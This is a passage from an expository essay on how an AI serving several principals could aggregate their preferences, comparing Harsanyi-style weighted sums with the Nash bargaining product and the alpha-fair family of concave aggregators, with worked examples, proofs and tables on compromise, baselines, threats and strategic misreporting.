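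Equal weights still assume that one unit of Alice's utility is as large as one of Bob's. Mongin proves that if the ranking must not depend on anyone's choice of zero or unit, but must still meet his added condition and the strong form of respect for unanimity, the AI always follows the same principal's preferences. So someone must either supply a conversion rate between the principals' utilities or drop one of the conditions. Nash's product needs no conversion rate because its ranking of two outcomes depends on a third, the one the principals would get without an agreement.

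Sen and the economist John Weymark also object that a sum of such utilities need not be a sum of well-being, an objection Greaves (2016) examines in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the point with a utility function equal to the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities total about 4.47. If one has ten units and the other none, the total is about 3.16. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher when well-being is shared equally. In general, the AI is exactly as averse to inequality in well-being as the principals are to risk to their own well-being, so it is neutral about inequality if they are neutral about risk.

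The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that it does not extend well to people who have their own subjective probabilities.

### What an objective that chooses compromise must give up

An objective that reliably picks the middle of a straight frontier has to abandon at least one of these premises:

- *The AI obeys the expected-utility axioms.* Maximizing the product of expected utilities breaks the independence axiom.
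- *The AI respects unanimous preferences between gambles.* Adding up the square roots of final utilities breaks this, as D showed.
- *Each principal obeys the axioms.* Someone who values a fair lottery for its own sake may not.
- *The AI has one ranking for all its decisions.* Giving everyone the same share of their best available result, recalculated for each set of options, breaks this.

None of these costs nothing, so it matters whether the extreme outcomes are bad enough to justify paying.

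### Whether linear principals want a compromise

*Total utilitarianism is fine*, another blog post, argues that the extreme outcomes are not a fault. People usually get less out of each additional unit of a good, so the frontier is curved and maximizing a weighted sum can already produce a middle outcome. Examples like the division remove the curvature, but we still have the intuition that a fair AI would share. By definition, a person with linear utility is indifferent between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing. If Alice would rather have the certain 50, her utility isn't linear and the example describes her incorrectly.

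The post extends this argument to the veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which someone judges a society without knowing which of its members they will be. Suppose Charlie is about to become either Alice or Bob, and neither of them minds risk. According to the post, Charlie should not be more cautious than the people he might become.

This is partly right about real people. But slightly curved utilities can still lead to extreme outcomes, as when Bob got only 2% with utility x^0.9. Some principals' utilities may also be close to linear over the amounts at stake. For example, a charity can buy about as many vaccines with its second million dollars as with its first.

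The argument is weaker than it looks even for truly linear principals. Being indifferent between 50 units and a fair toss for 100 doesn't make Bob indifferent between 50 units and nothing. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the AI gives Alice everything without any toss, and anyone who knows the weights can predict this.

So the defense of the sum needs some real uncertainty about who will benefit. Defenders have described cases with such uncertainty in online debates about AIs that merge. Suppose Alice and Bob contribute equally to a budget of 100, and each is equally likely to turn out to be the one who is slightly cheaper to serve. A unit of budget buys 1.1 units of cake for the cheaper one and 1 unit for the other. If they always divide the budget evenly, each gets either 55 or 50 units, or 52.5 on average. An AI with equal weights instead spends the whole budget on whoever is cheaper, so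 each has an even chance of getting 110 units or nothing, or 55 on average. If Alice's utility is linear in cake, she prefers the AI's policy.

The table gives Bob's expected utility when utilities are linear in cake and when they are the square root of the amount of cake. In the square-root case, the equal-weight AI spends about 52% of the budget on whoever is cheaper to provide for.

| Utility from x units of cake | What Bob knows | Even split of the budget | Equal-weight sum |
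|---|---|---|---|
| x | Either could be cheaper | 52.5 | 55 |
| x | Alice is cheaper | 50 | 0 |
| √x | Either could be cheaper | 7.24 | 7.25 |
| √x | Alice is cheaper | 7.07 | 6.90 |

As long as nobody knows whose utility takes fewer resources to raise, Bob expects to do better under the sum than with an even split, whether his utility is linear or square-root. Once he learns that it is Alice's, he gets nothing under the sum if his utility is linear, but is only about 2% worse off than with an even split if it is square-root.

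Even before anybody knows the costs, the linear deal works only if the weights are almost equal. When Bob is cheaper to serve, the AI serves him only if 1.1·w2 is greater than w1, so Alice's weight must be below about 0.524. By the same reasoning, it must be above about 0.476. At 0.53, she gets the whole budget whatever the costs are, and Bob should refuse. With more uncertainty about the costs, the deal works for a wider range of weights. If a unit of budget bought two units of cake for the person who is cheaper to serve, any weight for Alice between 1/3 and 2/3 would work.

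Uncertainty about which decision the AI will face can play the same role. In the discussion of the post about CEV, someone imagines three outcomes worth (0, 4), (1, 1) and (4, 0) to two people. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between the first two or between the last two. An AI that helps whoever is worse off picks (1, 1) both times. An AI that maximizes the equal-weight sum picks (0, 4) in one case and (4, 0) in the other, so each person expects 2 instead of 1. Any weight between 1/4 and 3/4 gives the same result. This is a strong argument against compromising separately on every decision, but an AI that looks for a compromise among whole plans would choose the same plan as one that maximizes the sum.

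### Lies, outside payments and defection

Critics of the sum reply that these deals suit only very idealized parties. While Alice and Bob are negotiating the weights, each has a reason to exaggerate how expensive they are to serve, because a higher weight would make up for it. Once they have fixed the weights, each has a reason to understate that expense, because the AI spends the budget on whoever seems cheaper. Suppose Alice is cheaper to serve, but Bob falsely convinces the equal-weight AI that a unit of budget buys him 1.21 units of cake. This lie gets him the whole budget if their utilities are linear, but shifts only about 5% of it to him if their utilities are square roots.

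The discussion under *Total utilitarianism is fine* contains an answer to the worry about lying. Maximizing total utility is a goal for outcomes, and nobody thinks we can reach it just by asking people for their utilities. Any objective, including those that favor compromise, needs a procedure for getting honest information from people. This is true, but honest information is harder to get when a small lie can win everything.

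Outsiders can exploit the same sensitivity without lying. Suppose Alice and Bob are equally expensive to serve, and a friend of Alice's offers to sell the AI flour for 1% less if Alice gets the cake. The equal-weight AI accepts the offer and gives Alice the whole cake, even though Bob paid for half of it.

The loser of such a deal also has a strong incentive to break it. Once a Bob with linear utility learns that Alice takes fewer resources to satisfy, he can expect nothing from the AI, but 50 units of cake if he can take back his half of the budget. A Bob with square-root utility would gain only about 2% by leaving, so a small penalty could keep him in. Enforcement therefore matters much more when principals have linear utility. If nobody can withdraw their resources after the AI starts, Bob's regret doesn't undermine the deal, and the calculation he made beforehand still holds.

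People who can't withdraw their resources may still be able to stop the project before it starts. In the discussion of the CEV post, one participant thinks it acceptable for an AI to leave some people worse off, provided they couldn't have predicted it would be them. Another replies that they would have to be unable to predict it even with full knowledge of how the AI works, because otherwise they would have reason to study the design and try to shut the project down if they found they would lose.

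### The theorem as an impossibility result

Mongin thinks the theorem works better as a source of impossibility results than as a foundation for utilitarianism. Someone who accepts the expected-utility axioms for the principals and the AI, along with the theorem's other conditions, cannot follow the philosopher John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off. Some writers on AI apply the same reading to voluntary agreements.

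Suppose Alice and Bob have linear utilities and could each get 30 of the 100 units without an agreement, perhaps because fighting over the resource would destroy 40. Both would gain from any split that gives each of them more than 30. But unequal weights would leave one of them with nothing, and equal weights would make all splits of the 100 units tie, so neither would be guaranteed even 30. No weights can guarantee a split that makes both better off. On this reading, Harsanyi's conditions are too strict for an AI that has to represent an agreement.

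This result depends on the frontier being straight and on the need for consent. If both people have square-root utilities and the same alternative of 30 units, any weight for Alice between about 0.40 and 0.60 gives each of them at least 30, and they can choose among those weights. A designer who builds an AI out of concern for everybody doesn't need consent, so the designer doesn't have to offer each person a better deal than fighting. A defender of the sum in the CEV discussion accepts that people with all-or-nothing goals may end up worse off.

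Linear principals who do need each other's consent can still toss a coin and build a maximizer for the winner, as Dai's two AIs could have done. A participant in the CEV discussion finds this unsatisfying, because the principals have to work out the compromise themselves and the AI they build does not embody their joint preferences. This complaint is weak if the AI has only one resource to hand out and the loser can't back out, but much stronger if the AI will later make decisions that nobody foresaw, because an AI that serves only the winner has no reason to look for a compromise in those decisions.

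## How the Nash product selects a compromise

An AI can look for a compromise in every decision, including those nobody foresaw, if it multiplies the principals' gains instead of adding their utilities. A principal's gain is u − d, where d is the utility they would have without an agreement. With two principals, the AI maximizes

(u1 − d1)·(u2 − d2)

over the feasible points that leave neither of them below their d. This quantity is the Nash product, and (d1, d2) is the disagreement point. If Bob's gain is zero, so is the product, however well Alice does.

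The AI can get the same result by maximizing the sum of the logarithms, ln(u1 − d1) + ln(u2 − d2), since a product is largest where its logarithm is largest. This sum is a concave aggregator, so an extra unit of gain adds less to the score when the person's gain is already large. For example, raising a gain from 1 to 2 adds as much as raising one from 50 to 100.

Changing the scale or zero point of someone's utility doesn't change which point the Nash product selects. If each of Alice's utilities u becomes 4u + 1, her disagreement utility changes in the same way, so the 1 cancels out of her gain. Every product becomes four times as large, and the same point still has the largest one. With the sum of square roots, adding 100 to Alice's utility was enough to leave her with none of the resource.

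### Nash's four conditions

Nash did not start from the product. In *The Bargaining Problem* he asked what two rational bargainers of equal skill should expect to get, wrote down conditions for a reasonable answer, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the conditions as follows:

- *Pareto optimality.* The rule picks a Pareto optimal point.
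- *Symmetry.* If the two principals could swap places without changing the problem, they get the same utility.
- *Scale invariance.* The outcome doesn't depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility.
- *Contraction independence.* If some options disappear but the chosen point and the disagreement point remain, the choice stays the same.

The proof is short. Only one point can have the highest product, because if two points shared it, the point halfway between them would have a higher one, and the AI can reach that point by tossing a coin. Scale invariance allows us to put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and the best point at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did, and call it (1 + a, 1 + b), with a + b above zero. Mixing a small chance t of this point into (1, 1) would give a product of

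(1 + ta)(1 + tb) = 1 + t(a + b) + t²ab,

which is greater than 1 when t is small enough, although 1 was supposed to be the maximum.

So the feasible set lies on or below the line u1 + u2 = 2. We can draw a square that contains the set, has one side on this line and is symmetric between the two principals. If every point in the square were feasible, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the rule to pick (1, 1). The actual feasible set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by contraction independence the rule must pick that point here too.

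Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four conditions. Suppose the options are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.55, 0.55), and A is then removed. Alice can now get at most 0.55, while Bob can still get 1, but C still has the highest product. One could object that Alice has lost bargaining power, because she can no longer offer to give up A if Bob gives up B. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticized the condition in 1975 and proposed a rule that would shift the compromise in Bob's favor in this case.

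The condition looks better for an AI that faces a different set of options every time. Adding the unwanted option Z = (−1, 0) made a range-normalizing AI switch from C to B, but it doesn't change the choice of an AI that maximizes the Nash product, provided the disagreement point is still (0, 0).

Nash meant his rule as a prediction, but the designer of an AI would use it as a prescription, as an arbitrator might. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two people take turns proposing how to divide a good until one accepts. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that as the players become more patient, the outcome approaches the division with the highest Nash product. An AI that maximizes the product would therefore give two patient principals roughly what they could have negotiated themselves.

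### The division and the menu again

To count the principals unequally, the AI raises each gain to the power of that principal's weight. In logarithms, it maximizes

w1·ln(u1 − d1) + w2·ln(u2 − d2).

According to Kıbrıs, these weighted versions satisfy all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. From here on, the weights add up to 1, and the disagreement point is (0, 0) unless stated otherwise.

In the division of 100 units, Alice gets x and Bob gets 100 − x. At the best split, moving a sliver from one to the other leaves the score unchanged:

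w1/x = w2/(100 − x), so x = 100·w1.

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, maximizing the Nash product gives Alice 60 units and Bob 40, whereas maximizing the weighted sum gave Alice all 100. An error of 0.02 in her weight now shifts two units, when before it could shift all 100. With equal weights, losing 1% of what the AI sends Bob no longer changes the split, and the AI still sends 50 units to each person.

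On the menu, equal weights lead to C, which has a product of 0.3025, while A and B have products of zero. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the AI prefers to give A some probability p. Alice's expected utility is then 0.55 + 0.45p and Bob's is 0.55(1 − p), so the AI maximizes

0.6·ln(0.55 + 0.45p) + 0.4·ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1/9. The AI chooses C with probability 8/9 and A with probability 1/9, and the expected utilities are 0.60 for Alice and about 0.49 for Bob. (This preference for a lottery over both of its prizes is where the product breaks the independence axiom.)

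| Alice's weight | Weighted sum: Alice, Bob | Nash product: Alice, Bob | Chance of A under the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 1, 0 | 0.56, 0.54 | 2% |
| 0.60 | 1, 0 | 0.60, 0.49 | 11% |
| 0.80 | 1, 0 | 0.80, 0.24 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 1, 0 | 0.95, 0.06 | 89% |

Maximizing the Nash product selects C for the same range of weights as maximizing the weighted sum. Outside that range, the selected outcome moves gradually toward one person's favorite as the weights change, whereas under the weighted sum it jumps there.

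The outcome changes continuously with the weights as long as every weight is positive and all the principals can gain at the same time. As the weights approach some final values, the outcomes the AI chooses must approach a point that is best for those values, and there is only one such point, so the outcome can't jump. Weights of zero are an exception. Suppose an AI decides how much of $100 to give Alice and, separately, how to split another $100 between Bob and Carol. If Bob's weight is 0.0001 and Carol's is 0.0003, Bob gets $25 and Carol gets $75, and swapping the weights swaps the amounts. If both weights are exactly zero, every split ties. A designer can avoid this by giving everyone some minimum weight.

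The product also produces a compromise between Dai's paperclip and staple AIs. If a ruinous war would leave both with nothing, the merged AI maximizes 0.90p·0.89(1 − p), where p is the probability that it pursues paperclips. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the AI tosses a fair coin between the two goals, even though paperclips are slightly easier to achieve. Nash had foreseen bargains in which the parties agree to let chance decide who benefits.

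If an AI has to pick a single option without randomizing, the product can also select compromises that no weighted sum would. When the options are A, B and D = (0.45, 0.45), only D has a product above zero, so the AI picks it for any positive weights. Nash's proof assumes that lotteries are available, so it doesn't support the rule here, but an AI can still apply the rule.

### Implied weights

Raising Alice's utility by a small amount δ adds about w1·δ/(u1 − d1) to the logarithmic score. For small changes, then, the AI acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum with the weights

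w1/(u1 − d1) and w2/(u2 − d2).

These are the implied weights. At the point the AI chooses, they also apply to large changes. If another feasible point had a higher weighted sum under these weights, mixing in a small chance of it would raise the product, by the same argument as in Nash's proof. So the point with the highest Nash product also has the highest weighted sum under its own implied weights, although other points may tie with it.

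In the division with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the implied weights are 0.6/60 and 0.4/40, both equal to 0.01. With equal weights, every split gives the same sum, and the product picks out one of them. Similarly, on the menu, the implied weights at (0.60, 0.49) are 1 for Alice and about 0.82 for Bob, which give A, C and every lottery between them a total of 1. In both cases, the implied weights are exactly those at which an AI maximizing a weighted sum would switch from one extreme outcome to the other, and the AI maximizing the product chooses a point between the two.

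In an example from *The Bargaining Problem*, Bill and Jack have nine small items between them and no money. Each item has a utility for each man, and a man's utility for several items is the sum of his utilities for them.

| Item | Owner | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
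| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

The Nash product is highest if Bill hands over everything except the box and gets the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. This implies weights of 1/12 for Bill and 1/5 for Jack, so a unit of Jack's utility counts 2.4 times as much as a unit of Bill's. Jack therefore gets the ball, even though he values it at 1 and Bill values it at 2. An AI that added up the utilities would leave the ball with Bill. It would also be indifferent about who gets the whip, the bat and the hat. Depending on how it broke those ties, Jack could end up anywhere from 2 units worse off to 4 units better off than without a deal.

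The ratio of 2.4 comes from the items on offer, not from anyone's choice, and other items would give a different ratio. If we doubled all of Jack's utilities, the ratio would fall to 1.2, but the trade would be the same.

The implied weights cancel out any difference in scale, including real differences in how much people care. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* gives an example in which Alice and Bob share 100 tokens that are worth a cent each to her and $10 million each to him. The Nash product gives them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and half a billion dollars is lost. The essay attributes this loss to too small a set of options. If Bob can pay Alice, he should take all the tokens and give her half of the billion dollars, which the Nash product also recommends once payments are among the options. Nash pointed out that bargainers who can pay each other in money, and value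 it linearly, end up with equal profits.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader finds it absurd that Alice should get $500 million for tokens that are almost worthless to her. The reply is that Alice and the other party are in the same position, since neither gets anything without the other's consent. That is a good answer if Alice can block the deal, but it is much weaker when an AI is distributing tokens that nobody owned beforehand. Many of the things principals want from an AI also can't be paid for with money.

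### A scale on which the sum and equality agree

The implied weights give another way to describe the rule. Suppose an AI divides 100 units between Alice, whose utility is the number of units she gets, and Bob, whose utility is the square root of his number. With equal weights, the Nash product gives Alice 66.7 units and Bob 33.3, for utilities of 66.7 and 5.77. Now divide all of Alice's utilities by 66.7 and all of Bob's by 5.77, so that both have a utility of 1 at this split. On the new scales, this split has the highest possible total utility, which is 2. It is also the best split for whoever is worse off, because any split that gave both people more than 1 would have a total above 2.

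Such a rescaling exists whenever all the principals can gain together. With equal weights, only the Nash point both gives everyone the same rescaled gain and maximizes the total. De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, credits this result to Harsanyi (1959). Online essays on AI have since used it to argue for making the Nash product the default when nobody knows how to compare utilities, because a utilitarian and an egalitarian who can't agree on a scale could both accept this rescaling. With unequal weights, the rescaled gains still all equal 1, and the sum uses the original weights.

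The result is less of a reconciliation than it seems, because we can find the scales only after finding the Nash point. A utilitarian who thinks that one unit of Bob's utility is worth as much as one of Alice's has no reason to accept scales that make Bob's unit worth more than eleven of hers. On the original scales, maximizing the total gives Bob a quarter of a unit, while equalizing utilities would give him 90.5 units.

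The Nash point's 33.3 units lie between those two figures. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, explains that this always holds for two people but can fail for three. If the whole resource is worth 10 to Alice, 5 to Bob and 1 to Carol, and utilities are linear, maximizing the total gives Bob nothing, and equalizing utilities gives him a utility of about 0.77. Maximizing the Nash product gives each person a third of the resource, which is worth 1.67 to Bob, more than he gets under either of the other two objectives.

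### What each principal is sure to get

When n principals have equal weight, the feasible set is convex and disagreement utilities are zero, maximizing the Nash product gives each principal at least 1/n of the most utility they could have without pushing anyone below zero. The three people here each get a third of the resource, which is the least the Nash product could have given them.

The proof uses the implied weights. Let g1, ..., gn be the utilities at the Nash point. With equal weights, the implied weights are proportional to 1/g1, ..., 1/gn, and the Nash point has the highest weighted sum under them. At that point the sum is g1/g1 + ... + gn/gn = n. So every feasible point satisfies

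u1/g1 + u2/g2 + ... + un/gn ≤ n.

At the point where Alice gets her maximum, M1, nobody is below zero, so the other terms are all at least zero and M1/g1 is at most n. Hence g1 is at least M1/n, and the same argument works for everyone else.

With unequal weights that add up to 1, the same steps show that each principal gets at least their weight times their maximum. Under the Nash product, a weight of 0.6 therefore guarantees Alice at least 60% of her maximum, and she got exactly 60% in both the division and the menu examples. If the disagreement utilities aren't zero, the guarantee applies to gains over those utilities.

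A principal often gets more than this guarantee. In the example where Alice and Bob ranked ten goods in opposite orders, each is guaranteed a utility of 27.5, and the point with the highest product gives each of them 40. But with a million principals and a single resource, each may get only a millionth of it.

De Clippel compares the guarantee with a lottery that makes each principal dictator with probability 1/n. If each dictator's choice leaves the others with nothing, the lottery gives each principal exactly 1/n of their maximum on average, so nobody prefers it to the Nash point. But a principal who also benefits from another's favorite outcome can do better under the lottery. For example, suppose the feasible utilities for Alice and Bob form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The Nash product picks (1, 1), which is also Bob's favorite. Alice's favorite is (2, 0), so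 a coin toss between dictators would give her 1.5 on average instead of 1.

Economists generally regard the guarantee as a modest demand, and *Axiomatic bargaining theory* (2025) counts it among the classical and uncontroversial conditions. Karos and Rachmilevitch point out in *The Midpoint-Constrained Egalitarian Bargaining Solution* that giving everyone equal utility can violate it. When Alice had linear utility and Bob had square-root utility, equality would have given her 9.5% of her maximum. In 1983, Hervé Moulin used the guarantee to derive Nash's rule another way. He showed that among rules that always pick a single point, only Nash's satisfies both the guarantee and contraction independence.

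### Baselines and threats

All of this depends on the disagreement point. In the division with equal weights and linear utilities, the Nash product gives each person what they would have without an agreement plus half of what remains, so Alice gets

50 + (d1 − d2)/2.

If a fight would leave Alice and Bob with 30 units each, each gets 50. If Alice then prepares a more destructive attack, so that a fight would leave her with 20 units and Bob with none, her share rises to 60, even though carrying out the threat would hurt her too. She gains from any threat that would hurt Bob more than it hurts her, and Bob can reason in the same way. The principals may therefore put their effort into becoming more dangerous to each other before the AI acts.

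Nash's first paper excluded threats by assuming that neither party could affect the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to parties who can make threats. The extended theory helps us predict what such parties will do, but that is little reason to build an AI that rewards them for making threats.

A designer can respond by fixing a baseline that the principals can't change, such as what each had on some past date. The principals will still argue about the date, and a powerful principal may not join if the baseline is far below what they could get alone.

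Setting each principal's baseline at their worst option makes the outcome depend on options that nobody wants. Adding Z to the menu would lower Alice's baseline from 0 to −1, even though the AI would never choose Z. An AI with equal weights would then count her as already well off, and it would choose B with about 80% probability and C otherwise. Alice's expected utility would fall from 0.55 to 0.11.

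Nalebuff (2019) asks why we should measure each party's gain over disagreement rather than their sacrifice relative to their ideal. The two approaches have similar claims to fairness, but Nalebuff notes that disagreement can really happen, whereas both parties usually can't have their ideal at once. On a straight frontier, both approaches lead to the same compromise. An even split of the 100 units gives Alice and Bob equal gains and requires equal sacrifices.

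### Caution and feigned boldness

The Nash product gave Bob only a third of the units when his utility was the square root of his share and Alice's was linear. More generally, if Alice's utility is x^a and Bob's is x^b, they divide the resource in the ratio w1·a to w2·b, so being more cautious, which means having a lower exponent, reduces a person's share just as a lower weight would. With b = 0.1 and a linear Alice, Bob gets 9 units. He still has at least half of his maximum utility because he highly values his first few units, but he might reasonably object that Alice gets more because he fears ending up with nothing.

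The more risk-averse player also gets less in a model that doesn't rely on Nash's conditions. In Rasmusen's *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020), two players each choose how tough to be, and more toughness increases the risk that talks break down. So the rule describes reasonably well how cautious people do in negotiations. That supports using it for predictions, but it is a poor reason to use it in an AI that is supposed to look after those people.

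The Nash product also gives people a reason to pretend to be less risk-averse than they are. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units and both have square-root utilities. If both are honest, each gets 50. If only Bob claims to be indifferent to risk, he gets 66.7. If both claim it, each gets 50 again. Kıbrıs describes a similar game in which the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff, and each side does best by acting indifferent to risk, whatever the other does.

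Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian proved in 1979 that claiming to have linear utility is generally the best strategy, and that for a single good it leads to an equal division. These lies do little harm, and can even help a cautious Bob, who gets 50 units instead of 33.3 when Alice's utility really is linear. Exaggerating how much one cares achieves nothing, because rescaling a person's utilities doesn't change which outcome the Nash product selects. But overstating one's disagreement utility by one unit gains half a unit if the AI believes it.

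The problem is harder if the AI doesn't know which goods each principal prefers, because the principals can then lie about that too, and no single strategy is always best. Kıbrıs reports that, for a large class of two-person rules, when both people declare linear utilities in equilibrium, they get the division they would have reached by starting from equal shares and trading at market prices. That is a respectable outcome, but it comes from the equal starting shares and the trading rather than from the particular rule.

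An AI could also avoid asking about preferences. In the procedure of Echenique and Núñez, one party proposes a set of options. The other either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must choose. If the first party selfishly offered only a few options, the other could reply with an equally small and selfish set, so the first party has a reason to be generous. Echenique and Núñez prove that if both parties play well at every stage, the result is always a compromise as they define it. But their compromise isn't the Nash point, and the procedure works only for two parties.

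### Splitting one principal into several

Suppose Bob represents two partners with identical interests. If they register as a single principal with the same weight as Alice, they get 50 of the 100 units. If they register as two principals and all three weights are equal, they get 66.7. Economists call the reverse case, in which people can lose by bargaining as a group, the joint-bargaining paradox. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, find that forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members when every outcome requires everyone's agreement, but that it can benefit them in other situations.

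The AI can remove the incentive by dividing Bob's weight between the partners. If Alice has 0.5 and each partner has 0.25, the partners together get 50 units again. So the weights should depend on the people or stakes involved rather than the number of names on a list. This may be difficult to enforce when a company can set up subsidiaries or a user can open more accounts. The weighted sum is at least as vulnerable to duplication, since a second copy of Bob at full weight would give his side everything.

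### Principals who cannot gain

If the AI can't make Carol better off than she would be without an agreement, her gain is at best zero, and so is the product of everyone's gains. The AI is then indifferent between helping Alice and Bob as much as possible and doing nothing. Nash avoided this problem by considering only cases where both parties can gain. The natural fix is to maximize the product of Alice's and Bob's gains alone, without letting Carol fall below her disagreement utility.

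If the AI leaves anyone who can't benefit out of the product, the outcome can change abruptly. Suppose Carol's utility is a thousandth of her share of the 100 units, and Alice's and Bob's utilities are linear in theirs. Each person gets a third of the resource, because rescaling someone's utility doesn't change which split maximizes the product. Carol would still get a third if her utility were a billionth of her share. But if it were exactly zero, the AI would drop her and divide everything between Alice and Bob. An AI that can't tell whether Carol cares slightly or not at all would have to make a large decision on very little evidence. Side payments would soften this problem, since Carol could sell her third.

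Sometimes every option leaves somebody worse off than at the baseline. The AI can't simply multiply the gains then, because two losses of 10 multiply to 100, the same as two gains of 10. This would usually happen with thousands of principals and the present situation as the baseline, because almost any change hurts someone. The AI would be unable to act without a lower baseline, and the principals would again have to agree on one.

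## Other concave aggregators and how far each moves toward equality

The Nash product belongs to a family of aggregators that runs from the plain sum to a rule under which only the worst-off principal counts. A single number α, zero or larger, fixes the position in the family. With gains measured from a disagreement point of (0, 0), the AI maximizes

u1^(1−α)/(1−α) + u2^(1−α)/(1−α).

At α = 0 the formula is u1 + u2. At α = 1 it divides by zero, so we define that member by a limit. For any other α, subtracting the constant 1/(1−α) from each term doesn't affect the choice and turns the term into (u^(1−α) − 1)/(1−α), which approaches ln u as α approaches 1. The member at α = 1 is therefore the sum of logarithms, which is highest where the Nash product is highest.

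*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) expresses the effect of α as an exchange rate. If Alice's utility u1 is higher than Bob's utility u2, the AI will take up to (u1/u2)^α units from her to give him one, as long as the changes are small. When her utility is four times his, the most it will take is 2 units at α = 0.5, 4 at α = 1 and 16 at α = 2. The rate grows without limit as α increases, so in the limit the AI accepts any loss to Alice that leaves her better off than Bob, however little Bob gains. This limiting rule is maximin, which maximizes the utility of whoever is worst off.

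*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) traces the family to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who in 1970 applied formulas for risk aversion to inequality aversion. Network engineers use the family to share bandwidth. According to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018), the Internet's transmission control protocol corresponds to α = 2.

### Sharing one unit

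Suppose the AI shares one unit of a resource between Alice, who gets 4 units of utility from the whole of it, and Bob, who gets 1. Write k for Alice's 4. If her share is x, the utilities are kx and 1 − x. At the best split, moving a sliver from one person to the other leaves the score unchanged:

k·(kx)^(−α) = (1 − x)^(−α), so x/(1 − x) = k^((1−α)/α).

| α | Alice's share | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Total |
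|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| limit (maximin) | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The person who gets more utility from the same amount of the resource receives the larger share when α is below 1 and the smaller share when α is above 1. The Nash product divides the resource equally but leaves Alice with four times Bob's utility. Only maximin makes the utilities equal, by giving Bob 80% of the resource.

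The total at the Nash point is 37.5% below the highest possible total, and Bob's utility is 37.5% below the most that the worse-off person could have. The two losses are equal for every k, because the total and Bob's utility are each (k + 1)/(2k) of those maximums. When α is not 1, the two losses differ. If Alice got 1,000 units of utility from the whole resource, maximin would give her about 0.1% of it and the total would be about 2, while the Nash product would still split it evenly for a total of 500.5.

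A small α hardly helps Bob. At α = 0.1, Alice gets more than 99.999% of the resource. Unequal weights can also produce a lopsided split when α is small. If both people get the same utility per unit but have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, Alice gets 98% at α = 0.1 and 55% at α = 2. The 98% matches her share under the weighted sum when both had utility x^0.9. So an aggregator produces a compromise only if it is concave enough to offset the differences in weight and efficiency that the AI is likely to meet.

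Chen and Hooker object that nobody knows how to choose α, because it has no meaning apart from its role in the formula. The exchange rate seems to give α a meaning, since a designer can ask how many units Alice should give up for Bob to gain one when she has four times as much as he does. An answer of 4 means α = 1. But when Alice has ten times as much, people may well give answers that imply a different α. Chen and Hooker prefer to set a threshold in units of utility and give priority to everybody whose utility is within that distance of the lowest. A threshold of zero gives the plain sum, and a very large one gives priority to the worst off throughout.

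### How much the aggregator has to bend

Under a weighted sum, points with equal scores lie on straight lines. When α is above zero, they lie on curves that bow toward the origin, more sharply as α rises. The AI still chooses the feasible point on the highest curve that reaches the feasible set.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* says, in roughly these words, that the level curves and the frontier touch at a single point if the level curves bend more than the frontier does. When the frontier bulges outward, even straight level curves meet this condition. A flat stretch requires level curves with some bend, and where the frontier bends inward, the level curves must bend more sharply than it does. The single point is a compromise only if the curve and the frontier have the same slope somewhere in the middle. When 100 was added to Alice's utility in the division, the slopes matched nowhere in the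 middle, and the sum of square roots gave Bob everything.

Inward bends in the frontier matter only if the AI can't randomize. Suppose it can't, and the frontier is the curve √u1 + √u2 = 1, which runs from (1, 0) through (0.25, 0.25) to (0, 1). With equal weights, this is a level curve of the aggregator with α = 0.5, so every point on it ties. With the same weights, the AI picks an endpoint for any smaller α and (0.25, 0.25) for any larger α. When α is above 0.5, changing the weights lets the AI reach every other point between the ends.

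No weighted sum selects D from the options A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and D = (0.45, 0.45). A concave aggregator with equal weights selects D if 2·0.45^(1−α) is greater than 1, which holds for any α above about 0.13. When α is 1 or more, a utility of zero for anybody gives the lowest possible score, so the AI would choose the middle option however small its positive utilities were. It would prefer (0.01, 0.01) to A or B and lose 98% of the total utility.

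The Nash product can also miss a compromise. Suppose the options are (1, 0.1), (0.1, 1) and (0.3, 0.3). Their products are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.09, and no choice of weights makes (0.3, 0.3) win. With α = 2 and equal weights, it wins with a score of −6.7, against −11 for each of the others. A larger α can select compromises in deeper dents in the frontier, but for any finite α some dents are too deep.

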